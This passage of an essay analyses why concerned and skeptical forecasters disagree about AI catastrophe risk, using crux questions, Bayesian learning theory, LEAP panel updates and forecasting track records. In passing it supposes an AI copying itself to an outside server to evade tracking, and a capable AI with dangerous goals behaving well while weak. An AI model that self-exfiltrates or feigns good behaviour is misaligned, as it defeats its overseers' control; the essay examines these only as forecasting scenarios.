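| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If an evaluator makes the finding | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
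| Expected | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

The expected disagreement falls by about 5%, and the gap in percentage points falls by about one. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points for the expected gap, apparently because they applied the 5% from the logarithmic measure directly to the 22.7 points.)

The effect is this small because of the averaging rule. Each forecaster expects the answer to the crux to leave their own forecast unchanged on average, so if Yael and Blake agreed on the chance of the finding, the expected gap would stay at exactly 22.7 points. It shrinks only because Yael's probability for the finding is 9.3 percentage points above the combined figure and Yael's forecast differs by 11.1 points depending on the answer. Multiplying the two gives 1.03 points, which is the whole reduction, since Blake contributes almost nothing.

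A crux can therefore close a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether it will happen and at least one of them would change their forecast a lot depending on the outcome. The groups met the first condition better than the second. The median concerned participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. But without the finding, the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe would fall only from 25% to 22.8%. With it, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%, still far below the concerned group's 25%.

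The skeptics' low estimates also limited how large a change they could expect. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1% or higher. And seven years of news can provide only limited evidence about a period that runs to 2100.

Participants disagreed about what the finding would mean. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a system able to do all this, and willing to show it to testers, would probably share human goals. Five others in the concerned group would raise their forecasts by 5 to 20 points. Kim, a skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, because a self-copying AI that nobody could track down seemed "incredibly scary". Another skeptic, James, thought a model might only barely pass the test, and that people would respond by tightening their controls. Two more suspected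 that testers would have a reason to declare the threshold crossed.

The wording leaves room for such suspicions because the tests need only simulate real conditions closely, and the evaluator decides what counts as "effective". The question can resolve positively at any time, but it can't resolve negatively until December 31, 2030. Any reassurance for the concerned group would therefore build up slowly over the years.

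### Questions that matter to one side only

The two groups' lists of most informative near-term questions hardly overlapped. The concerned group would learn most from whether leading alignment researchers halve their risk estimates, whether major powers go to war, and whether anyone finds a convincing theoretical solution to alignment. The skeptics would learn most from whether superforecasters raise their estimates to 5%, whether a technology that could cause extinction looks likely by 2100, and whether an AI system swings a democratic election on its own initiative. The median person in each group would learn nothing from the same six questions, including whether the US economy grows by 4% a year and whether the government requires testing of AI systems before release.

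A question can be very informative to one side and still widen the disagreement. Riley's estimate of 30% would fall to 15% if the alignment researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire's skeptical estimate of one in a billion would not change either way. Since both think the researchers are unlikely to change their minds, the gap between them should grow from 30 points to about 33. For the median pair, this question would increase disagreement by 10%.

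The 2070 question, about a year of economic growth above 15%, mattered most to the concerned group and also tended to widen the disagreement within pairs. Every concerned participant thought such growth more likely than any skeptic did, with medians of 43% and 2%. But ten of the 22 participants said it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Vincent thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Stella replied, in effect, that an economy growing at 15% would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

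These rankings are shaky. When FRI repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, most of the skeptics' order below the first few questions turned out to be noise. The answers also depended on how long people thought. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters before 2030 would raise their forecast to 37%. After an hour on essentially the same question, the median answer was 17%, below where the group had started. People also didn't always behave as they had predicted. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their forecasts little, but several later lowered them because politicians had started paying attention.

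Better questions may exist. For *Conditional Trees*, a related FRI project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 new questions. According to Hadshar, eight superforecasters found the average new question with a 2030 deadline nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This shows how uninformative the popular questions are, but not that the new ones would bring the two sides together. A question can have a high VOI for superforecasters and still have a VOD of zero or less.

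Several cruxes together might also reduce the disagreement more than any one alone. FRI did not ask how people would react to combinations, and the cruxes are probably correlated, so nobody can simply add up the 5% reductions. *Conditional Forecasting As Model Parameterization* proposes that a forecaster instead adopt an opponent's breakdown of the problem, fill in their own probabilities and calculate the total. For a skeptic who gives no weight to alignment research, this would at least show which step they reject.

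### What each side expects after 2030

The groups were closer on some long-term questions. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. FRI also asked for the probability, within the next thousand years, of extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a fall in human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among skeptics.

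| At least one of the bad outcomes | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Each row is a separate median, so the columns need not add up. The concerned group placed nearly all of the risk in this century, while the skeptics spread it over the whole millennium. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, and three skeptics said it would never happen.

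In follow-up discussions, the skeptics explained why such capable AI might take centuries to become dominant. They thought it would still be unable to do some important tasks, as with self-driving cars. Its physical skills would lag behind its intellectual ones, and without physical skills it would struggle to control resources. Societies might also decide not to deploy it. The skeptics put the chance of that at about 20%, and the concerned group put it at 4%.

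Timing accounts for some of the gap, but the thousand-year agreement covers a broad set of bad outcomes, including a surveillance dystopia, or a halving of the population, from which humanity recovers. The two sides can agree on that set and still disagree sharply about extinction. Their medians for powerful AI deliberately wiping out humanity by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%. The medians for extinction through deliberate human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The two sides differ most about the goals and abilities AI systems will have.

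The skeptics thought that an AI system could have many different goals, few of which would require killing everyone. The concerned group replied that almost any ambitious goal takes resources that humans are using. The two groups disagreed only partly because the last survivors would be hard to reach. When FRI asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was still 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics.

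### What counts as good evidence

The fourth explanation is that the disagreement comes from more general habits of thought. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated predictions fail. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several logical steps. They also started from a different prior, based on what happened to species that met a more intelligent one.

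Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity would die out this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would go on living safely beside something much smarter. Teshi, a concerned participant, traced this to two ways of doing the same multiplication. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 97%. Both sides can calculate correctly and still disagree about which outcome is the default.

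The clearest measurable sign of such a difference is whose change of mind people would find informative. For the median skeptic, news that superforecasters had become worried was the most valuable information on offer, and news that alignment researchers had become less worried had no value. The concerned group ranked the alignment researchers far above the superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would probably take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign that something important had happened, rather than simply copy their peers.

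Still, the case for a clash of worldviews rests mostly on the researchers' reading of the discussions, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed it. One thought the concerned group's reliance on long arguments might be a side effect of its position, because skeptics can point to a historical record in which AI has never caused human extinction, while anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. Another replied that this does not make the arguments more reliable, since long chains of reasoning about the future usually turn out wrong, no matter who has to make them.

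A third commenter asked whether the concerned participants reason this way about everything or only about AI. If only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold, rather than applying a general method, which could itself be right or wrong. The project asked them only about AI. As a next experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest testing whether the same people split in the same way over other subjects, and whether trust in theoretical arguments goes with better or worse forecasts.

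## Judging whether new evidence will close the gap

In 2023 the concerned and skeptical groups expected that events up to 2030 would do little to narrow the gap between their forecasts. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and both sides can see the evidence. Bayesian theory gives some reason to expect that shared evidence will eventually produce agreement, but only if people agree on what the evidence means.

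### How shared evidence brings people together

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time. Ana thinks there is a 25% chance that it favors heads, and Ben thinks there is a 0.1% chance. Each head multiplies their odds that it favors heads by 60/40, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so how much their odds change depends only on the lead of heads over tails. If the coin favors heads, that lead grows by about 20 every 100 tosses.

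| Tosses | Lead of heads | Ana | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1% | 24.9 |
| 40 | 8 | 89.5% | 2.5% | 87.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 99.9% | 76.9% | 23.0 |
| 200 | 40 | Over 99.99% | 99.99% | Under 0.01 |

The tosses leave Ana's odds at 333 times Ben's in every row, but that ratio stops mattering once both are nearly certain. The gap between their probabilities more than triples in percentage points before it closes, so a widening gap doesn't prove that shared evidence is failing to bring people together.

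Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, trace the general idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who argued in 1954 that anyone who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a merging theorem that covers any stream of data, not just independent tosses. As QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains, the theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that Ben must give some probability to every event that Ana thinks possible. Ana can then be certain that, as the data accumulate, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, Ben can be certain of this too.

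The condition can fail even when neither person rules out any finite run of observations. Suppose Ana is sure that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and Ben is sure that it lands heads 50% of the time. Both consider every finite run of tosses possible, but Ana is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 60%, and Ben gives that zero probability. No number of tosses will make them agree. The XPT participants who gave extinction a probability of exactly zero violate the condition more plainly. Most other forecasters could satisfy it.

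The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement can take. The data include whether AI causes extinction by 2100, so two forecasters could satisfy the theorem by disagreeing until the end of the century and agreeing once they see the outcome. Until then, the evidence most certain to accumulate is that no catastrophe has happened yet, and that should change forecasts only slightly. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and places a quarter of that risk before 2030. If no catastrophe happens before 2030, the forecast should fall to 15/95, or about 16%.

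### When people are unsure what the evidence means

Ana and Ben knew how often each kind of coin lands heads, but nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI. Suppose researchers run a long series of safety tests, each with an alarming or a reassuring result. Ana doesn't know what share of results would be alarming if AI is dangerous, so she has a probability density f(p) over the possible shares p, and another, g(p), for the case in which AI is safe. Acemoglu and colleagues showed where her forecast ends up.

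1. If r of n results are alarming, the probability of that sequence in a dangerous world is the average of pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ over all values of p, weighted by f(p). In a safe world, the weights are g(p).
2. As n grows, pʳ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ becomes a sharper and sharper peak at the observed share, r/n, which settles at some long-run value ρ. Only the densities at ρ still matter.
3. The peak is the same in both averages, so it cancels when Ana divides one by the other.

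This leaves

limiting odds = prior odds × f(ρ)/g(ρ),

or, as a probability, 1/(1 + (prior odds against danger) × g(ρ)/f(ρ)).

If Ana considers every long-run share ρ possible in both worlds, the likelihood ratio f(ρ)/g(ρ) is finite. Even an endless series of tests then gives her no more evidence than the long-run share itself, with that finite ratio. Further tests measure the share more precisely, but they don't show which world it favors or by how much.

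Disagreement can therefore last forever, even when forecasters have very little doubt about the tests. Suppose Ana is 99% sure that the tests work. If they do, she expects about 71% of results to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 29% if it is safe, give or take half a point. She allows a 1% chance that the tests are worthless, which would make every share equally likely. Ben thinks the same, except that his figures are 69% and 31%. If the long-run share turns out to be 71%, Ana considers that result about 9,900 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and her forecast rises from 25% to 99.97%. Ben expected a share within half a point of 69%, so he concludes that the tests are worthless and stays at 0.1%.

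Ana and Ben now both expect 71% of future tests to be alarming. Their predictions about the data have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they would, but they still disagree about the danger. Before the first test, each was 99% sure of learning the truth and 99% sure that the other would not.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved that for every model in which people know exactly how evidence relates to the truth, some arbitrarily small doubt about that relationship produces lasting disagreement. The effect depends on how quickly the probability of a surprising share falls off. If it falls off as quickly as in a bell curve, the disagreement disappears as the doubt shrinks. If it falls off more slowly, according to a power law, some disagreement remains, and its size depends on how different the two people's expectations were. Under an inverse-square law, two people who start at 50% and expect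 alarming shares of 71% and 69% end up only a quarter of a percentage point apart, while two who expect 90% and 60% end up 26 points apart.

The slower kind of tail is more natural when people also doubt their own models, because a large surprise then makes them question the model as well as the conclusion. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of radioactive residue, which would look like proof of a secret weapons program if it were found at three sites in a country but would suggest faulty detectors if it were found everywhere. Similarly, a skeptic could treat a few alarming results from tests of AI systems as a warning, but treat a very large number as a sign that testers had built scenarios that always trigger alarming behavior.

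They also proved that when the doubt is small, people's beliefs can come very close together and stay close for a long time before separating. Both people interpret early evidence on broad questions the same way, but they interpret later evidence on finer distinctions differently. Two forecasters who agree for several years may therefore disagree later.

### When everyone's model is wrong

The truth might not be among the possibilities that either Ana or Ben considers. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that as evidence accumulates, a person's probability then concentrates on a set that may contain more than one possibility, and that the probability need not settle down. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed in a more general setting that this set consists of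 the possibilities closest to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

If the coin that Ana and Ben think lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time is actually fair, their two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. The lead of heads over tails will drift up and down without limit, and after 10,000 tosses it is typically around 100 in one direction or the other. A lead of 100 for either side multiplies the odds that the coin favors that side by about 4 × 10¹⁷. Ana and Ben will both become practically certain that the coin favors heads, later become practically certain that it favors tails, and keep switching forever. While heads lead by between 3 and 17, Ana will think that the coin favors heads and Ben that it favors tails. Most of the time they will agree on which side the coin favors, but they will be wrong because it favors neither.

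Forecasters whose models are wrong in different ways can become nearly certain of opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose Ana expects 60% of safety tests to be alarming if AI is dangerous and 40% if it is safe, while Ben expects 90% and 50%. The actual share is 55%, which is closer to Ana's figure for danger and Ben's figure for safety. After 110 alarming results in 200 tests, Ana's probability that AI is dangerous has risen from 25% to 99.9%, and Ben's has fallen from 0.1% to practically zero. More tests with the same share of alarming results would make both of them surer.

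### When the same event moves people apart

Psychologists have often seen people with opposing views both become more confident after reading the same material. In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical accounts of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents became surer that it is not. Researchers usually attribute such results to biased reasoning, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) identified conditions under which ideal Bayesians would also move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

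Two people may agree on how all the relevant factors are connected, including how likely each observation is in each situation, and differ only in their initial probabilities. If every factor they disagree about affects the observation only through the disputed claim, they must update in the same direction. They can update in opposite directions if some other factor also affects the observation, or affects both it and the claim. In the nuclear case, that factor might be a general view of technology. Supporters may think that even safe technologies often break down and that operators contain the damage, while opponents may think that a safe technology hardly ever breaks down.

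AI incidents could work the same way. Suppose a developer catches one of its AI systems copying itself to an outside server and shuts it down. Ana and Ben agree on how likely such an incident would be in a given year under each combination of whether AI is dangerous and which view of technology is right.

| View of technology | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe technologies often fail, and people contain the failures | 24% | 32% |
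| Safe technologies rarely fail | 39% | 7% |

Ben gives the first view an 80% chance. He therefore puts the probability of the incident at 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 39% = 27% if AI is dangerous and 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 7% = 27% if it is safe, so the incident is not evidence either way for him. Ana gives the first view only a 20% chance. Her probabilities are 36% and 12%, so for her the incident is three times as likely if AI is dangerous.

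Ana starts at 20% and Ben at 0.12%, the final medians of the two groups in 2023. After the incident, Ana's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%, and Ben stays at 0.12%. Her odds go from about 200 times his to about 600 times his. If Ben had given the first view a 90% chance, he would have lowered his forecast slightly. Neither has made a mistake. They disagree about how often safe technologies fail, and further argument about whether AI is dangerous would not address that.

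If Ben agreed that such incidents are three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, seven independent incidents would raise his estimate from 0.12% to 72%. The skeptics' low starting estimates are therefore a smaller obstacle to agreement than the lack of evidence that both sides interpret the same way.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results don't rule out this kind of reasoning, not that the participants in these studies used it. To see how common rational divergence is, they simulated networks whose structures allow it, with randomly chosen probabilities. It occurred in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the structure and how they drew the probabilities. Rational divergence was therefore possible but uncommon in the simulations, though these rates may not apply to the 2023 groups, which were not a typical pair.

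### What each side expects of the other

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved that if two people have different priors but agree on how the evidence relates to the truth, each expects new evidence to bring the other's forecast closer to their own. They expect more movement from better evidence. For a yes-or-no question, the result needs no other conditions. Neither person can expect the evidence to move their own forecast in a particular direction.

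Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a planned test has a 60% chance of an alarming result if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe. An alarming result would raise Ana's forecast from 20% to 43% and Ben's from 0.12% to 0.36%. A reassuring result would lower their forecasts to 11% and 0.06%. Ben thinks an alarming result has about a 20% chance, so he expects Ana's forecast to fall to 17.5% on average. Ana thinks it has a 28% chance, so she expects Ben's to rise on average, but only to 0.14%.

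Both expect the gap to shrink on average, although an alarming result would widen it to 42 points. Both also expect nearly all the change, in percentage points, to be in Ana's forecast, because Ben's is so close to zero that evidence of this strength can hardly shift it. Moving Ben's forecast much would take something close to proof. If a test could settle the question completely, Ana would expect a 20% chance that Ben's forecast would rise to 100%.

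Kartik and colleagues assume that the two people read evidence in the same way, and their conclusion can reverse when that assumption fails. In the example of the contained incident, Ben thinks the incident has a 27% chance whether or not AI is dangerous. If it happens, Ana's forecast rises to 43%, and if it doesn't, hers falls to about 15%. Ben therefore expects her forecast to average 22.8% after the year, which is further from his own than it is now. Ana expects Ben's forecast not to change, so neither expects the year's evidence to reduce the gap.

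Forecasters could diagnose a disagreement by each saying where they expect the other's forecast to be in two years. If both expect the other to come closer, they probably agree about what the evidence will mean, and waiting is worthwhile. If a skeptic expects the concerned side to become more worried while the danger stays small, the skeptic thinks the concerned side will misread the evidence, and the two need to discuss how to read it before it arrives.

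### What happened to forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has tracked some of the same people over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, in which respondents answered a question they had first answered nine months earlier. They were asked how high AI's impact would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

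| Group | Mean forecast, summer 2025 | Mean forecast, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 people who answered both times. Both groups raised their expectations, but superforecasters, who had expected less, raised theirs more. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", which was already the experts' most common choice.

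Some individual forecasts moved much more than these averages, in both directions. In the nine months between the two waves, with the same news available to everyone, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly the same dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists, and if so, when. It defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. Assuming panelists do agree, the median year was 2050 for experts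 and 2047 for superforecasters. In the XPT, which used a different definition, superforecasters had expected a broadly capable system 14 years later than experts did.

These years assume that the panel eventually agrees, so someone who holds both expert medians (80% and 2050) gives only a 40% chance that it will agree by 2050. The experts also gave a wide range of dates, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance of 2065 or later.

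LEAP also asked for forecasts of a measure published by METR, the AI evaluator. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the question is about METR's own measurements, forecasters don't have to argue about what that result means for it, much as with another toss of the coin.

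Later in 2026 several forecasters revised their dates sharply. But in August the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that its timelines had hardly changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

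Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

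As Acemoglu's theory describes, Lifland and colleagues used the surprise to revise their model as well as their forecast. They kept only the model's trajectories that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required the trajectories to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted progress was slower. They then considered why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Someone who distrusts the model could accept METR's figure and still reach a different date.

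The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the same direction. Earlier in the year, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Patel also cites METR's report on Anthropic, so these revisions are partly responses to the same evidence, not independent confirmation of it.

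Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Kokotajlo's odds are at least four times Erdil's, a small ratio compared with the several-hundredfold one between the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023. The two agreed on much more than Patel had expected and did not think the difference in probability was large.

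Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can have long timelines because they think benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor guide to progress toward human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Erdil and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's longer estimate comes from this view, not from expecting AI to score worse. He and Lifland could agree on every future benchmark score and still disagree about when AI will transform the economy, just as Ana and Ben agreed on the share of alarming tests but not on the danger.

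### Whether agreement on progress has brought agreement on risk

The published forecasts can't show whether the gap on catastrophe has narrowed too. LEAP's eighth wave had no question about catastrophe, and the summary of the ninth gives a median for experts but none for superforecasters. A direct test would be to ask the same people the same catastrophe question twice, as the institute did with AI's impact.

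Agreement about whether human-level AI will arrive probably does little by itself to close the gap. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires human-level AI first, and that a concerned forecaster at 20% and a skeptic at 0.12% both accept LEAP's 80% chance that it arrives by 2100. The concerned forecaster must then put the risk at 25% if it arrives, and the skeptic at 0.15%. If its arrival became certain, their forecasts would rise to those figures, and the concerned forecaster's would still be about 167 times the skeptic's. Evidence about AI progress can barely change the skeptic's forecast, because the skeptic already expects human-level AI but doubts that it would cause a catastrophe.

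Evidence about the speed of AI progress might do more, because a sudden arrival of advanced AI would leave less time to prepare. Assuming rapid progress, the experts in LEAP's ninth wave doubled their forecast of catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to 10%. The same doubling would raise a skeptic's forecast only from 0.12% to 0.24%.

A larger change could come if the skeptics begin to expect AI to become dominant sooner. In 2023 the median skeptic thought AI would need centuries to turn superior ability into dominance, and the skeptics placed most of the risk of very bad outcomes after 2100. If the progress of 2026 convinces them that this will take only decades, some of that risk should move into this century. How much is unclear, because the very bad outcomes included disasters from which humanity recovers, and the skeptics thought it very unlikely that powerful AI would deliberately wipe out humanity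 this century.

That doubt concerns what goals AI systems will have, and the two sides may read the same evidence about this differently. Patel reports that another important crux between Kokotajlo and Erdil was how well future AI systems will treat people once they far exceed humans in number and ability, and how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. If niceness in today's systems carries over to much more capable ones, each year of good behavior is reassuring. If a capable system with dangerous goals would also behave well while it is weak, that year has a likelihood ratio near one. More observations of current systems can't decide between these readings, for the same reason that more tests could not settle the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

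Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. According to Patel, Christiano also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. A year without a slowdown would provide strong evidence about the second forecast, but the first also depends on how governments, companies and the public respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that how AI goes increasingly depends on politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture, which nobody can forecast by extending a trend line. A year of rapid progress could therefore bring forecasters closer to agreement on what AI can do but leave them as divided as before on whether people will keep it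 under control.

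## Using track records to decide whom to trust

If neither argument nor new evidence brings the two sides together, a reader can still compare their forecasting records. The XPT allows a first comparison, because 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

### How the XPT's short-run forecasts turned out

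Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

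Individual participants did not beat two crude formulas, though, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times what a reader could have gained by picking the better group. But there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and it did not beat the trend.

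Accurate forecasters didn't lean one way on the dispute about 2100, so track records do little to settle it. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. But 38 questions give only a noisy measure of skill, which could hide a modest link.

### What the AI questions are worth

The groups did differ on four questions about AI. Each percentage below is the probability a group gave to what actually happened.

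| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio between the experts' and the superforecasters' views of AI progress. Multiplying the four gives about 65, which would move a reader from even odds to more than 98% confidence in the experts' view.

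Multiplying is correct only if the four results are independent, and they probably aren't. Three are tests of language models on text, and the same improvements in training raised all the scores. If the four results reflect a single surprise, that AI moved faster than expected, they provide about as much evidence as one question, and the ratio is between 2 and 4.

A rule from survey statistics gives a rough estimate for the cases in between. If each pair of N questions has correlation ρ, together they carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent questions, which is called the effective number of questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) uses the same idea to correct experts' scores. The typical ratio here is 2.8, so the combined ratio is about 2.8 raised to the effective number of questions.

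| Correlation between questions | Effective number of questions | Ratio in favor of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The climate forecasts are a further reason to be cautious about the AI experts' track record. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air as superforecasters did, and both groups' forecasts were far too high. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI. The AI and climate experts were mostly different people, but some of the AI experts' success may come from specialists' tendency to expect fast progress in their own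 field.

Being right about the speed of AI also doesn't make someone right about catastrophe. The skeptics of 2023 already expected AI to surpass people at most kinds of thinking by 2100, but doubted that it would kill them. Suppose a reader sees only a 25% chance that the group with the better picture of AI progress also has the better forecast of catastrophe, and otherwise trusts the two groups equally. A ratio of 2.8 then raises the weight on the experts from 50% to 56%, and a ratio of 65 raises it to 62%. The weighted average of the XPT's two extinction forecasts, 3% and 0.38%, rises from 1.7% to 1.8% or 2.0%. With that much doubt, whether the four results were independent hardly matters.

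The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. When both groups consider an event unlikely, the more skeptical group gains very little credit each time the event doesn't happen.

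### Forecasts made since 2022

Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Events they said were six months away took six to 18 months.

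Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Experts were badly wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

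Todd argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, so the review partly supports its author's earlier view. But two of Todd's formal forecasts were clearly wrong, and both underestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment, which suggests that they judge its near-term consequences better than its abilities.

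The forecasters most worried about AI have a mixed record. Epoch AI scored 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. For 2025, their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and much too low on one, a test of hacking skill. Their forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies was about half the actual figure. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later.

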